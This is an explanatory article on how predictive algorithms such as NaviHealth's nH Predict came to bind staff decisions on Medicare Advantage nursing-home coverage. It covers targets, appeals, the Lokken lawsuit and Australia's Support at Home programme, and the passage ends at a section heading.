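# When staff lose the final say over algorithmic recommendations in health care

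## Who decides when a model makes a recommendation

Health insurers, hospitals and public agencies use predictive models to estimate how much care a person will need, such as days in a nursing home, hours of therapy or a level of support at home. The models make these estimates by comparing the person with similar past patients. Some staff weigh the estimate against what they know of the patient and set it aside when it does not fit. Others follow it in nearly every case, because of a rule, a supervisor or habit.

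The best-documented disputes come from the United States and concern older people who leave hospital for a nursing home to recover. Medicare is the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Under its private alternative, Medicare Advantage, the government pays an insurer a set amount per member, and the insurer must cover at least what traditional Medicare covers. More than half of all Medicare beneficiaries now belong to such a plan, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF. The fixed payment gives insurers a financial reason to keep stays short. Many nursing homes, by contrast, earned more for decades by keeping patients as long as they could, as the STAT reporters Ross and Herman (2023) note.

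Prior authorization means that the insurer must approve a service before the patient receives it. Traditional Medicare rarely uses it, but according to KFF, 95% of Medicare Advantage members in 2026 are in plans that require it for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, the kind of nursing home that provides rehabilitation. Medicare's page *Skilled nursing facility care* defines skilled care as nursing or therapy that only professionals, or people they supervise, can give safely and effectively. Medicare pays for up to 100 days of skilled care in a benefit period, but only while the patient needs it daily.

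### From the hospital bed to the appeal

Mrs Hale, an invented patient, is 81, lives alone and has broken a hip. Her hospital doctor thinks she needs several weeks of daily physiotherapy, and the hospital asks her Medicare Advantage plan to authorise a nursing-home stay. The plan reviews the request itself or leaves it to a contractor.

Refusals at this point are not rare, and most stand. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024 in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The insurers refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and providers appealed 18% of those refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the ones appealed. About 17 of every 100 refusals were therefore overturned, and 83 stood. HHS OIG concludes that some patients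 were wrongly refused at the start. KFF suggests that insurers may also concede to keep cases from reaching an independent reviewer, since a loss there hurts the plan's quality rating. If so, the high reversal rate is a weaker guide to how many of the original refusals were wrong.

Mrs Hale's plan approves the nursing home, and she moves there. A model may already have played a part. Ross and Herman describe how NaviHealth, a contractor that manages rehabilitation for several large insurers, used an algorithm at two points. Its staff first ran it while a patient was still in hospital, to score her physical and mental function and gauge what care she would need next. They ran it again when she reached the nursing home, to produce a predicted length of stay in days. The software compared information about her, including her diagnosis, other medical problems, age, living situation and physical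 function, with a database of 6 million earlier patients. In this example, Mrs Hale's predicted length of stay is 17 days.

A case manager is the first to read the algorithm's output. At NaviHealth this was a nurse or therapist who gathered the records, ran the algorithm and recommended either more care or a denial. Mrs Hale may never see it. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents Medicare patients, told Ross and Herman that her clients did not receive the algorithm's report and that she often found it only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said it routinely shared the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

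On day 15 Mrs Hale still cannot use the toilet alone. Her therapists can say so, and everyone else relies on the record they write, but they cannot make the plan pay. The case manager can recommend a longer stay, and the insurer's physician reviewer can grant it or end payment. The *Organization determinations* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise to review a refusal based on medical necessity before the plan issues it.

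An insurer that stops paying does not formally discharge the patient, and Mrs Hale may stay if she pays the bill herself. But *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, points out that patients who are refused coverage often have to find the money or go without the care. A payment denial can therefore have the same effect as a discharge.

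The nursing home must give Mrs Hale a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage at least two days before coverage stops. If she objects, she has until noon on the day before the termination date to appeal, according to Medicare's page *Your right to a fast appeal*. Her appeal goes to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside reviewer under contract to Medicare. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, explains in *Beneficiary Family Centered Care-Quality Improvement Organization (BFCC-QIO) Review* that an appeal made in time bypasses the insurer. Appealing a refused admission is slower because the insurer reconsiders its own decision first, and the case may then go to an independent review body, a hearings office, an appeals council and a federal judge. According to CMS's *FFS & MA NOMNC/DENC*, only patients who have already appealed receive the detailed explanation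 of why coverage is ending, so Mrs Hale must decide whether to appeal before she has the full reasons.

Acentra Health, which hears these appeals in 29 states, explains the reviewer's test in its *Webinar Questions and Answers* (2026). The reviewer asks whether the patient needs daily skilled services that only a skilled nursing facility can provide safely and effectively. A predicted date is not part of the test. She can meet the test without any prospect of full recovery, because care that maintains function or slows decline also counts. Living alone does not by itself entitle her to stay.

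Winning an appeal may extend coverage by only a few days. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) describes an 82-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis and a broken leg. She received her first termination notice seven days into a stay that her doctors expected to last at least eight weeks. She appealed that notice and five more over the next six weeks, which took an estimated 20 hours of work a week, and left after the last denial. Her pressure wounds worsened and she lost the leg. Lipschutz's group, the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which helps patients with such appeals, chose this case, and its account does not mention an algorithm. Other patients also file repeat appeals, and Acentra's figures, which Lipschutz reports, show that its reviewers disagreed with the insurer in 77% of them. Since January 2025, an insurer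 that tries to end coverage again after losing an appeal must state what has changed in the patient's condition.

### Advice, decisions and authority

Whether Mrs Hale's 17 days was advice or a decision depends on what happens to a person who departs from it. Use of a model is advisory when its output is one input among others and a person may depart from it without needing permission or facing a penalty. Use is binding when the output settles the outcome, either because a rule forbids departing from it or because departing brings punishment or routine reversal. An override is a person's decision that replaces the model's recommendation in a particular case.

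Formal authority is the power to decide that a rule, contract or job description gives someone, while effective authority is the power someone has in practice to change the outcome. In Mrs Hale's case, the physician reviewer has the formal authority to end payment. If he signs whatever the case manager sends him, she has the effective authority. But if she sends him a denial whenever the predicted date arrives because she would otherwise be in trouble, neither of these licensed professionals is really deciding.

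A human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before a model's output takes effect, is therefore only weak evidence that the person really decides. Insurers told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that their automated systems may only approve care and that every final denial on medical grounds must come from a physician. That claim concerns formal authority, and it may well be accurate. The subcommittee's staff worried about authority in practice, because nurses and doctors might face pressure to rubber-stamp what the software recommends, even where it can only approve. Two senators asked three insurers about both matters in 2026, in letters that the senior signatory's office published under the heading *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. In the letter to Humana, they ask whether it is still company policy that AI cannot make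 a final adverse decision. They separately ask what the company does to keep predictive technologies from unduly influencing its clinicians, which a truthful yes to the first question would not answer.

### Four ways in which advice becomes binding

An organisation can take effective authority away from its staff without announcing it. This section describes four common ways this happens, each with an invented example.

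- A rule forbids overrides. An assessor enters a client's answers, the software assigns a support level, and the assessor has no right to change it.
- An override needs permission. A nurse who wants to keep a patient past the predicted date must first obtain a regional director's approval.
- Targets reward agreement. A therapist's annual rating falls if her patients stay longer, on average, than the model predicted.
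- A later reviewer reverses disagreement. A case manager recommends another week for a patient, and head office turns the recommendation into a denial, as it nearly always does.

A flat ban on overriding recommendations is the easiest rule to find, because someone has to write it down or build it into the software. Australian aged care has such a ban. A permission requirement also leaves evidence, but its effect depends on how quickly and how often permission is granted. Staff keep most of their discretion if a director usually agrees within an hour, but a three-day wait amounts to a refusal when a patient's coverage ends in two days.

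Targets are harder to judge because they can affect decisions about individual patients, even though a manager can truthfully say that no target applies to any single patient. Suppose a case manager has 20 patients, each with a predicted stay of 15 days, and her target allows her to exceed the 300-day total by 5%, or 15 days. Two patients who each need eight more days will use up that allowance unless others go home early. After that, every extension she requests counts against her, however good the medical case for it.

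When staff decisions are reversed, an employee keeps the formal right to disagree with the model, but her disagreement doesn't change the result, so she may eventually stop disagreeing. Some reversals are correct, and reading the notes and reaching a different view is part of a second clinician's job. Reversal makes the model's recommendation binding when the result follows the model's number regardless of what the notes contain. The physician review that federal rules require was meant as a check on denials, but it can also overturn a case manager's decision to continue care.

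These mechanisms combine easily. A case manager may at the same time need permission, have a target to meet and expect her decision to be reversed. Removing one of these constraints would not give her back the final say.

### What goes missing

When staff lose the final say, the decision can leave out facts that the model never received. NaviHealth's algorithm took account of living situation, but a category such as "lives alone" does not show whether the bathroom is up a flight of stairs, or whether the daughter who promised to help has since fallen ill. The past data also have gaps. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay is not a biological variable, because people also leave nursing homes when they cannot pay or their insurance is poor. A model trained on such records bases its predictions on how long similar people stayed,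 which may be much less time than they needed.

Even a perfectly calibrated prediction makes a poor deadline. If 17 days is the median stay for patients like Mrs Hale, a 17-day cut-off will be too early for about half of them, and those will tend to be the sicker half. The prediction is still useful for planning her return home, and several former NaviHealth employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm helped them understand patients' needs.

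The prediction also leaves out anything that has happened since staff ran the model. Mrs Hale may catch pneumonia on day nine, or recover faster than expected. "We cannot know at the admission what will happen later," the biostatistician Ruth Etzioni told Ross and Herman. Staff can run the model again with new data, but somebody has to notice the change and have a reason to act on it.

Finally, binding use removes the person who must answer for the individual case. In *Mental Health and AI in Case Management*, Fink-Samnick (2026) asks who is accountable when an AI-supported decision affects someone's life, and under binding use that question is hard to answer. The case manager followed the number, the physician relied on the case manager, and the people who built the model had never heard of Mrs Hale. Prashant Vaishnava, a physician and former medical director at another firm that manages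 care for insurers, told Ross and Herman that, by the older professional standard, a medical reviewer is responsible for everything in the file, whether it runs to two pages or 300. Reviewers can meet that standard only if they have time to read the file and the power to act on what they find.

### Automation bias is a different problem

Staff may also follow a model too readily when nobody is pressing them to. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite other evidence that should lead one to reject it. A case manager with this bias sees 17 days, skims the therapist's note about the toilet and concludes that Mrs Hale is probably ready. She doesn't think to disagree, although she is free to. Researchers have studied automation bias in experiments, where nobody's job depends on the answer.

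Two colleagues read the same note and correctly judge that Mrs Hale is not ready, but the organisation makes no use of their judgement. One is forbidden to override the recommendation. The other is allowed to, but is afraid to speak up because the last person who asked for extensions lost her job.

These problems need very different remedies. Training, or having clinicians record their own view before they see the prediction, may help against automation bias. Neither helps someone who already disagrees but cannot say so, and a course on thinking critically about algorithms would be almost insulting to her. She needs a change in the rule, the target or how the reviewer above her behaves.

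The rate at which staff follow a model's recommendations does not show why they follow them. If an insurer's staff followed the model in 98 of 100 cases, the model may have been right in all 98, or staff may have been biased towards its answer, forbidden to overrule it or afraid to. Telling these explanations apart requires finding out what staff thought before they saw the recommendation, and what happened to the last few who said the model was wrong.

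## Recognising pressure to follow the model: the NaviHealth discharges

For NaviHealth, some of that information is public. STAT, a health news outlet, published four investigations by Ross and Herman in 2023, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints them in full. The reporters had internal documents and messages. They also spoke to five former employees for the July article, three for the November article, and one current and one former employee for the December article. Some of these may be the same people.

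The company gave its fullest answer later, in a lawsuit. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) reports that NaviHealth now has about 2,000 case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, and 122 medical directors, who are the physician reviewers. So the people who spoke to STAT are a very small part of the workforce, and probably a discontented one. The documents are stronger evidence than their accounts, partly because the company has confirmed two of the practices they describe, a length-of-stay target and a set of referral rules.

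Nobody disputes that physicians had the formal power to refuse payment. The dispute is over whether they and the case managers who prepared the files were still free to disagree with the algorithm.

### What nH Predict takes in and puts out

Ross and Herman describe a case manager running NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The case manager typed in the diagnoses, then chose answers from menus about how much trouble the patient had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. Within minutes the software estimated a stay of 17 days. The case manager doubted the figure at once, having seen many like it, but had 27 patients to look after and had looked after 40 in one recent week.

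The full output is a six-page report. Besides a length of stay and a target discharge date, it estimates the patient's mobility and mental capacity, and the therapy and home help she will need. According to UnitedHealth Group, it also estimates the risk of readmission and shows where similar patients went afterwards. The company presents the report as an aid to planning, and much of it clearly is. For example, a family that learns in the first week that the patient will need a carer has time to find one.

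The predicted date is not part of Medicare's test, so it can affect coverage only if someone treats it as evidence of what the patient needs. At least one physician did so in the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder whose plan used NaviHealth in 2019. The algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when her notes recorded that she could not dress or use the toilet without help. Two days before the denial, according to records that Ross and Herman obtained, a NaviHealth medical director cited the prediction when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

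UnitedHealth Group says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. Walter's case does not directly refute this, because she had a different insurer and UnitedHealth did not yet own NaviHealth.

Outsiders have had no way to check the predictions' accuracy. NaviHealth had published no study of the algorithm's performance and could not point Ross and Herman to a peer-reviewed one. A spokesperson said the database covers other Medicare Advantage members but did not give its exact sources. The company has not disclosed enough to show whether the database includes people whose stays NaviHealth itself cut short. If it does, the algorithm will have learned from earlier denials, and its estimates will be too low.

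### After the 2020 purchase

Tom Scully, who had run Medicare under George W. Bush, built NaviHealth around software he bought for $6 million. The company offered to manage patients' care for the first 60 to 90 days after they left hospital and to share any savings with the insurer. It began working for UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, in July 2019. In May 2020 the group's Optum division bought NaviHealth in a deal worth $2.5 billion. By late 2023 NaviHealth was managing rehabilitation for plans with more than 15 million members, including plans run by Humana, a UnitedHealthcare competitor.

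Former employees told Ross and Herman that the prediction had helped them anticipate a discharge before the purchase, but afterwards it became a target date. Managers objected when employees tried to extend a stay past that date or authorise a more expensive facility, and asked those who did so repeatedly whether they needed retraining. "It was very much about following the algorithms," one former reviewer said.

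The clinical workforce grew a great deal after the purchase, and Optum wanted everyone to have the same training and give the same answers to coverage questions, which may explain part of the change. But staff said the standard answers tended to favour the cheapest type of care and the predicted date. Optum probably did not introduce the whole problem, given what the medical director wrote about Walter in 2019.

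The former employees describe a series of instructions and reactions, each of which a manager could defend separately. None of the four articles reports that managers told staff outright that they no longer made final decisions. Such an announcement would have been odd, because case managers had never had the formal authority to refuse payment and the physicians kept theirs.

One training document, which the company updated soon after the purchase, covered nursing homes that resisted a discharge. If a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, the case manager was to reply that the projections came from a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients around the country, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said that the document was not absolute and that its purpose was to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question could do that if the case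 manager was free to accept the answer. But it also means that the nurse has to justify an exception to the average, whereas Medicare's test starts with what the patient needs.

Another training document told case managers to mention the tentative discharge date on the first visit, so that a later denial would not surprise the patient, and again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. Although early warning is considerate, a script that includes a denial from the first visit makes little allowance for a patient who recovers more slowly than predicted.

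Ross and Herman report that NaviHealth directed case managers to schedule their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact projected date. But according to UnitedHealth Group, nH Predict only helps to set review dates, and the case manager decides the schedule by clinical judgement. At each review, the case manager either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director. Even by the company's account, the prediction influences when someone asks whether payment should stop. Two patients with identical needs could face that question about two weeks apart if one had a prediction of 14 days and the other 30.

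Gary Bent's case suggests that NaviHealth would give way on a particular discharge date and then keep pressing for an early one. Bent, a retired physics professor, went to a nursing home in 2022 after brain surgery, and his doctors expected him to need eight weeks there. His wife Gloria said that NaviHealth rang her with a discharge date of 4 July, halfway through that period, before the nursing home's staff had evaluated him. NaviHealth would not discuss his care, but said that its policy is to run the algorithm after such an evaluation. It dropped the 4 July date and issued its first denial on 23 July, about six weeks into his recovery. Gloria Bent won two appeals and lost a third a few days later. Her husband came home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day, where he spent three weeks recovering from bacterial meningitis. Nobody has shown that the discharge caused the infection.

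### The complaints of 2021

In 2021, NaviHealth staff in at least two states noticed that physicians were ending payment for seriously ill patients whom the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. The staff complained in internal messages that Ross and Herman later read. Two of the patients could go home, according to the algorithm, but still needed days of intravenous antibiotics. Medicare counts intravenous treatment as a skilled service, and one employee called these cases "pretty clear cut-and-dried". Another had explained such a case twice without getting the denial reversed.

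LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, told the Senate about a similar patient. The algorithm predicted 13.2 days, although 16 more days of intravenous medicine were to follow. Casey Schwarz, a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, was more cautious than the employees, saying it is hard to know without all the details of each case whether such denials broke Medicare's rules. Some patients can get intravenous medicine at home, for instance, though in one of the cases the family was not comfortable giving it.

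When the employees pressed for an explanation, a supervisor told them that one physician, who had repeatedly overturned their recommendations, "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The supervisor added that they should keep documenting their cases as well as they could, because any process that handled so many complicated cases would produce some poor decisions.

A senior clinical manager at NaviHealth told Ross and Herman that the company had not been aware of complaints about antibiotics or about a physician not reading the reports. The manager said that NaviHealth trains its physicians to read every document in a case and to decide by Medicare's coverage rules. That may be true of the training. But if the supervisor's reply never reached senior management, the company had no working way to learn that one of its safeguards had failed.

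These messages are the best evidence of staff objections in the case. The employees wrote them at the time, for each other, and had recorded their own clinical view before the physician ruled. Automation bias is therefore unlikely to explain what the case managers did, because they had looked at the patient and disagreed with the date.

The physicians' reasons are much less certain. Ross and Herman conclude that the physicians deferred to the algorithm. A physician who skipped the notes may well have relied on the predicted date, but he may also have judged by the diagnosis alone or refused out of habit. The messages also don't show how often physicians accepted a recommendation to continue or turned a recommended denial into an approval, because staff had no reason to complain about those cases. An investigator would need the counts in both directions, since careless reading alone should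 produce some mistakes in the patient's favour.

UnitedHealth Group later said that case managers can approve continued coverage themselves and refer a case to a physician only when they cannot determine that the care is medically necessary. If that was true in 2021, it is hard to see why a physician overturned recommendations to continue coverage, since those cases did not need to reach a physician. Either the rule was different then, or case managers had the power to approve coverage but did not feel able to use it. The second would be more serious, and reading the written policy would not reveal it.

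### The 3% and 1% targets

According to internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman, NaviHealth's 2022 target for case managers was to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. For 2023, it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to patients' combined days, so if ten patients were projected to stay 100 days in total, the 2023 target was to keep that total under 101.

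The 1% figure appeared in one case manager's performance goals, under the instruction to "ensure appropriate utilization", and again in a presentation to a larger group. The presentation showed staff's monthly results against the target. They met it early in the year but rose above it in the summer.

NaviHealth did not deny that the target existed. A spokesperson said it was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. The spokesperson said that if a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons, but they would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone. UnitedHealth said it was false that NaviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care". Former case managers said supervisors were intensely focused on their length-of-stay numbers.

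In company-wide data covering hundreds of thousands of patients, stays that are longer than predicted and stays that are shorter largely cancel out, so a good model might well come within 1% of the total days. One case manager has far fewer patients, so her total depends much more on luck.

An example with invented figures shows how much more. Suppose a case manager handles 300 patients a year, each with a predicted length of stay of 17 days. The predictions are right on average, but individual stays differ from them with a standard deviation of 6 days, and the errors are independent. The predicted total is 300 × 17 = 5,100 days, so a 1% target allows her 51 days. The standard deviation of the total is 6 × √300, or about 104 days. Her allowance is therefore about half a standard deviation, and about 31% of case managers would miss the target by chance. Under the 3% target, the allowance is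 153 days, and about 7% would miss it.

Now suppose she gets ten more days for each of ten patients who need them. That uses 100 days, nearly twice what the 1% target allows, for only one patient in 30. The table gives the chance of missing each target in this and some other situations, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Invented situation | Misses the 3% target | Misses the 1% target |
|---|---|---|
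| 300 patients, no extensions | 7% | 31% |
| 300 patients, ten of whom stay ten extra days | 31% | 68% |
| 300 patients who need half a day more than predicted, on average | 49% | 83% |
| 600 patients, no extensions | 2% | 24% |
| 25 patients in a single month, no extensions | 34% | 44% |

The table includes a row for 600 patients because a constant caseload of 27 people who each stay 17 days means almost 600 patients a year. Having more patients makes luck only slightly less important. The monthly row matters because the presentation reported results by month, and over one month the 1% figure is close to a coin toss. In practice, errors would also not be independent. A Covid outbreak in one nursing home delays several patients at once, which makes the totals even less predictable.

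Sick patients use up the allowance fastest. Former case managers told Ross and Herman about a woman whose stroke had paralysed her right side. The algorithm gave her 20 days. The average stay for severely impaired stroke patients is almost double that, so three patients like her could exhaust the 51 days.

Short stays have the opposite effect. The 2023 goal counted patients who quickly returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. If NaviHealth entered them at their actual length of stay, a patient predicted to stay 17 days who went back to hospital on day 5 would improve the case manager's figures despite the bad outcome, because the 12 unused days would offset other patients' longer stays.

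The target did not necessarily force anyone to deny care. Case managers can also shorten stays honestly, by ordering equipment early or finding a home-care agency before the last week. A supervisor who actually looked into the reasons for a miss would often find bad luck or sicker patients, and take no further action. To judge the pressure on case managers, we therefore need to know what happened to them after they missed the target.

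### Amber Lynch's dismissal

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist in Georgia, is the only one of the three former case managers in the November article who gave her name. She told Ross and Herman that supervisors held her personally to the 3% target and then to the 1% one. NaviHealth put her on a performance plan and gave her chances to improve, then fired her in the spring of 2023. By her account, the company fired her for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for missing deadlines for filing documentation. She said that her daily patient load had made her fall behind.

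Her dismissal shows that missing a length-of-stay target could be part of a case for firing someone. It does not show that the target alone was enough, because she might have been fired for the late paperwork anyway. UnitedHealth's statement that it does not base reviews solely on adherence to the predicted stay is consistent with her dismissal, but it would also be consistent with a workplace where everybody feared missing the target. Colleagues who see someone leave after missing it may not know about the late paperwork, or may doubt that it was the real reason.

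Lynch and the other two said that managers or physicians refused most of the extension requests that case managers dared to make. Her best-known example involved a 78-year-old man who could not manage the stairs at home when his predicted discharge date arrived after knee surgery. A manager told Lynch to ask whether the nursing home had trained him to go up and down on his bottom. The director of rehabilitation replied that the man was not safe on the stairs and would not be doing that. Lynch found the conversation humiliating. She also said that Medicare's rules did not seem to support a longer stay for him, so the case is better evidence of how managers handled a doubtful discharge than of a wrongful denial.

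Supervisors also tracked appeals for each case manager. Lynch recalled hearing that her number of appeals was high and that she should ask patients why they were appealing. In one meeting, a supervisor presented figures showing that appeals had added tens of thousands of days to rehabilitation stays in the first months of 2023. NaviHealth said that it might ask for the reasons to understand unresolved problems, and that it was not trying to intimidate anyone.

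A case manager does well on both measures only when the patient leaves by the predicted date and does not appeal. If the patient stays longer, the case manager's length-of-stay figure gets worse. If a denial goes out on that date and the patient appeals, the appeals figure gets worse, and so does the length-of-stay figure, because appeals have typically added several days.

Patients who won an appeal could soon face another denial. One former case manager said that a supervisor told her to request updated medical records immediately after a successful appeal so that the review could begin again. Her impression was that another denial followed "99.9% of the time". NaviHealth said that sometimes an obstacle to discharge, such as the lack of a wheelchair ramp, had been resolved, and that sometimes the company disagreed with the outside reviewer.

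### Cases that frontline staff could not approve

The December article concerned an earlier stage, the request for admission. NaviHealth had written rules listing requests that its frontline nurses and therapists could not approve themselves and had to send to a physician. Ross and Herman found these categories in the documents:

- most people who already lived permanently in a nursing home
- people with dementia or another cognitive impairment that affected their ability to take part in daily therapy or benefit from it
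- people moving to a skilled nursing facility from a long-term care hospital
- people with wounds, even wounds that exposed bone

NaviHealth later made exceptions for some nursing-home residents, such as those with a new feeding tube, a new breathing tube or intravenous antibiotics. Sources at the company told the reporters that these cases were a small minority.

These rules took away frontline reviewers' formal authority to approve some cases and sent those cases to physicians, the only people who could deny them. If a woman broke her hip while living in a nursing home, her case went to a physician, whereas a nurse could approve care for a woman with the same fracture who lived in her own flat. The rules were unrelated to any prediction of how long a patient would stay.

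Referring these patients to a physician did not in itself deny them coverage, and the company's justification is reasonable on its face. It said that they often had complicated problems and that deciding on coverage required a physician's expertise. Whether the rule served as a safeguard or mainly led to denials depends on what the physicians did. The current employee and the former one said that denial was by far the most common result, though neither knew the actual rate. NaviHealth rejected their description but said that it did not know its denial rates either, and without counting the results it could not know whether the review was useful.

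On 8 November 2023 managers told frontline staff that they no longer had to keep to "very strict parameters". A current employee was astonished, saying "You tied our hands so tight". NaviHealth confirmed the change and said that an internal review had found more cases that frontline staff could handle. It denied that government pressure was the reason. Federal auditors were due to begin examining insurers' denials the following January, so the timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that the audits prompted the change.

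The new freedom had limits. Frontline reviewers could now approve nursing-home residents who met Medicare's criteria as determined by InterQual, another algorithmic tool, owned by a company that UnitedHealth bought in 2022. The employee also said managers had asked staff to log each approval for such residents in a spreadsheet. The employee refused, and NaviHealth's spokesperson said she knew of no such instruction. If the request was real, it subtly pressured staff to refer cases rather than approve them, because they had to account only for their approvals.

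NaviHealth had used nH Predict at this stage too. The current and the former employee said that the company used it to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. UnitedHealth Group says that case managers have not used it for any part of these reviews since May 2023, which implies that they did before. UnitedHealth Group also says that its medical directors never relied on the algorithm to refuse an admission.

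### The inspector general's figures

HHS OIG's 2026 study of admission refusals compares NaviHealth with insurers and other contractors, which the STAT articles could not do. The 19 insurers in the study have 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in nursing-home care. In June 2024 NaviHealth processed half of all their requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. It refused 14%, while insurers that processed requests themselves refused 11% and other contractors 9%. When patients appealed a NaviHealth refusal, the insurers reversed it 97% of the time. The trade outlet Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed refusals.

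HHS OIG asks whether insurers properly train and oversee the contractors they hire. The question is fair when insurers overturn nearly every contested refusal, though it is odder to ask of UnitedHealth, which owns NaviHealth. The difference between 14% and 11% is weaker evidence, because NaviHealth's patients, and the plans that choose to use it, may differ from others.

These numbers don't measure the effect of nH Predict. They cover people trying to get into a nursing home, not people whose stays an insurer cut short, and the company says case managers had stopped using the algorithm for admissions a year earlier. A companion report supports this reading. According to Becker's, NaviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of those for inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, higher rates than those of insurers or other contractors. The company says it does not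 use nH Predict for either. If so, NaviHealth refuses a great deal of care without the algorithm, and an organisation that switched off such a tool but kept the same targets and referral habits might see little change.

In one result relevant to the referral rules, insurers and their contractors refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. The figures cover all 19 insurers and date from seven months after NaviHealth lifted its restrictions. They lend some support to what the two employees said about nursing-home residents, but also suggest that the problem was wider than one company's rules.

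The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations looked at the earlier period and found that refusals of nursing-facility admissions accelerated significantly once NaviHealth began managing those admissions for UnitedHealthcare. Here too it is difficult to isolate one cause, because UnitedHealthcare was automating other parts of its reviews in the same years, and UnitedHealth Group points out that the subcommittee examined several tools besides nH Predict.

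It is still unknown how many of the refusals were wrong. For *Medicare Advantage Organizations' Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024), the HHS Office of Inspector General plans to review medical records for a sample of cases to find out how many refused admissions met Medicare's coverage rules. One of the three projects in that series is still active.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

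Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry. His estate and others sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, hoping to represent everyone who had lost benefits because of nH Predict. The "90% error rate" often attributed to the algorithm comes from their complaint's claim about how many denials were reversed.

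The complaint cites the STAT articles, as Healthcare Dive reported at the time, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm them. UnitedHealth said the case had no merit and that it did not use nH Predict for coverage decisions. It has since renamed NaviHealth as Home & Community Care, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, though court papers still use the old name.

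In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and physicians would make the decisions, and the judge held that the plaintiffs could try to prove that the company broke this promise.

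The remaining question is narrow, and answering it may not settle the larger one. UnitedHealth could show that a physician made every denial and win on formal authority, even if case managers worked under the pressure Lynch describes. UnitedHealth Group argued along these lines when the plaintiffs asked for records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined staff. It wrote that case managers do not issue denials, so their performance measures could not show that medical directors relied on nH Predict. Instead, it offered the criteria for evaluating medical directors and documents to show that their pay did not depend on how many requests they approved or denied.

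In the March 2026 *Order*, a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota called documents about case managers "directly relevant" and told UnitedHealth to produce their evaluation, pay and discipline records back to November 2017. The company must also hand over material on the algorithm's development, including whether anyone designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and on the savings it expected from buying NaviHealth. The judge ruled only on which documents the plaintiffs may see, not on whether the allegations are true.

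These records may have gaps. UnitedHealth Group told the court that NaviHealth's personnel files are in at least three databases with no central search and don't include managers' notes. A file may therefore omit the reason for a dismissal. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota also excused the company from producing the algorithm's data, rules and source code. The case might therefore show how people at NaviHealth used the predictions, but not whether the predictions were any good.

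Progress since then has been procedural. In May, the *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents, and the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) then moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on class certification to 14 September. In August the two sides were arguing over a new defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) objects that the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the case was still moving towards class certification over the summer, and no court has yet decided whether nH Predict took the place of the physicians.

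## Recognising rules that forbid overriding: aged care and hospital wards

At NaviHealth, the written rules allowed physicians to disagree with the algorithm, but people still argue about whether they could in practice. Australia's Support at Home programme, which helps pay for services such as cleaning, gardening and physiotherapy for older people who live at home, is easier to classify. An algorithm sets each person's funding level, and an assessor who thinks the level is wrong has no legal power to change it.

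Support at Home began in November 2025. By June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

### From the interview to the budget

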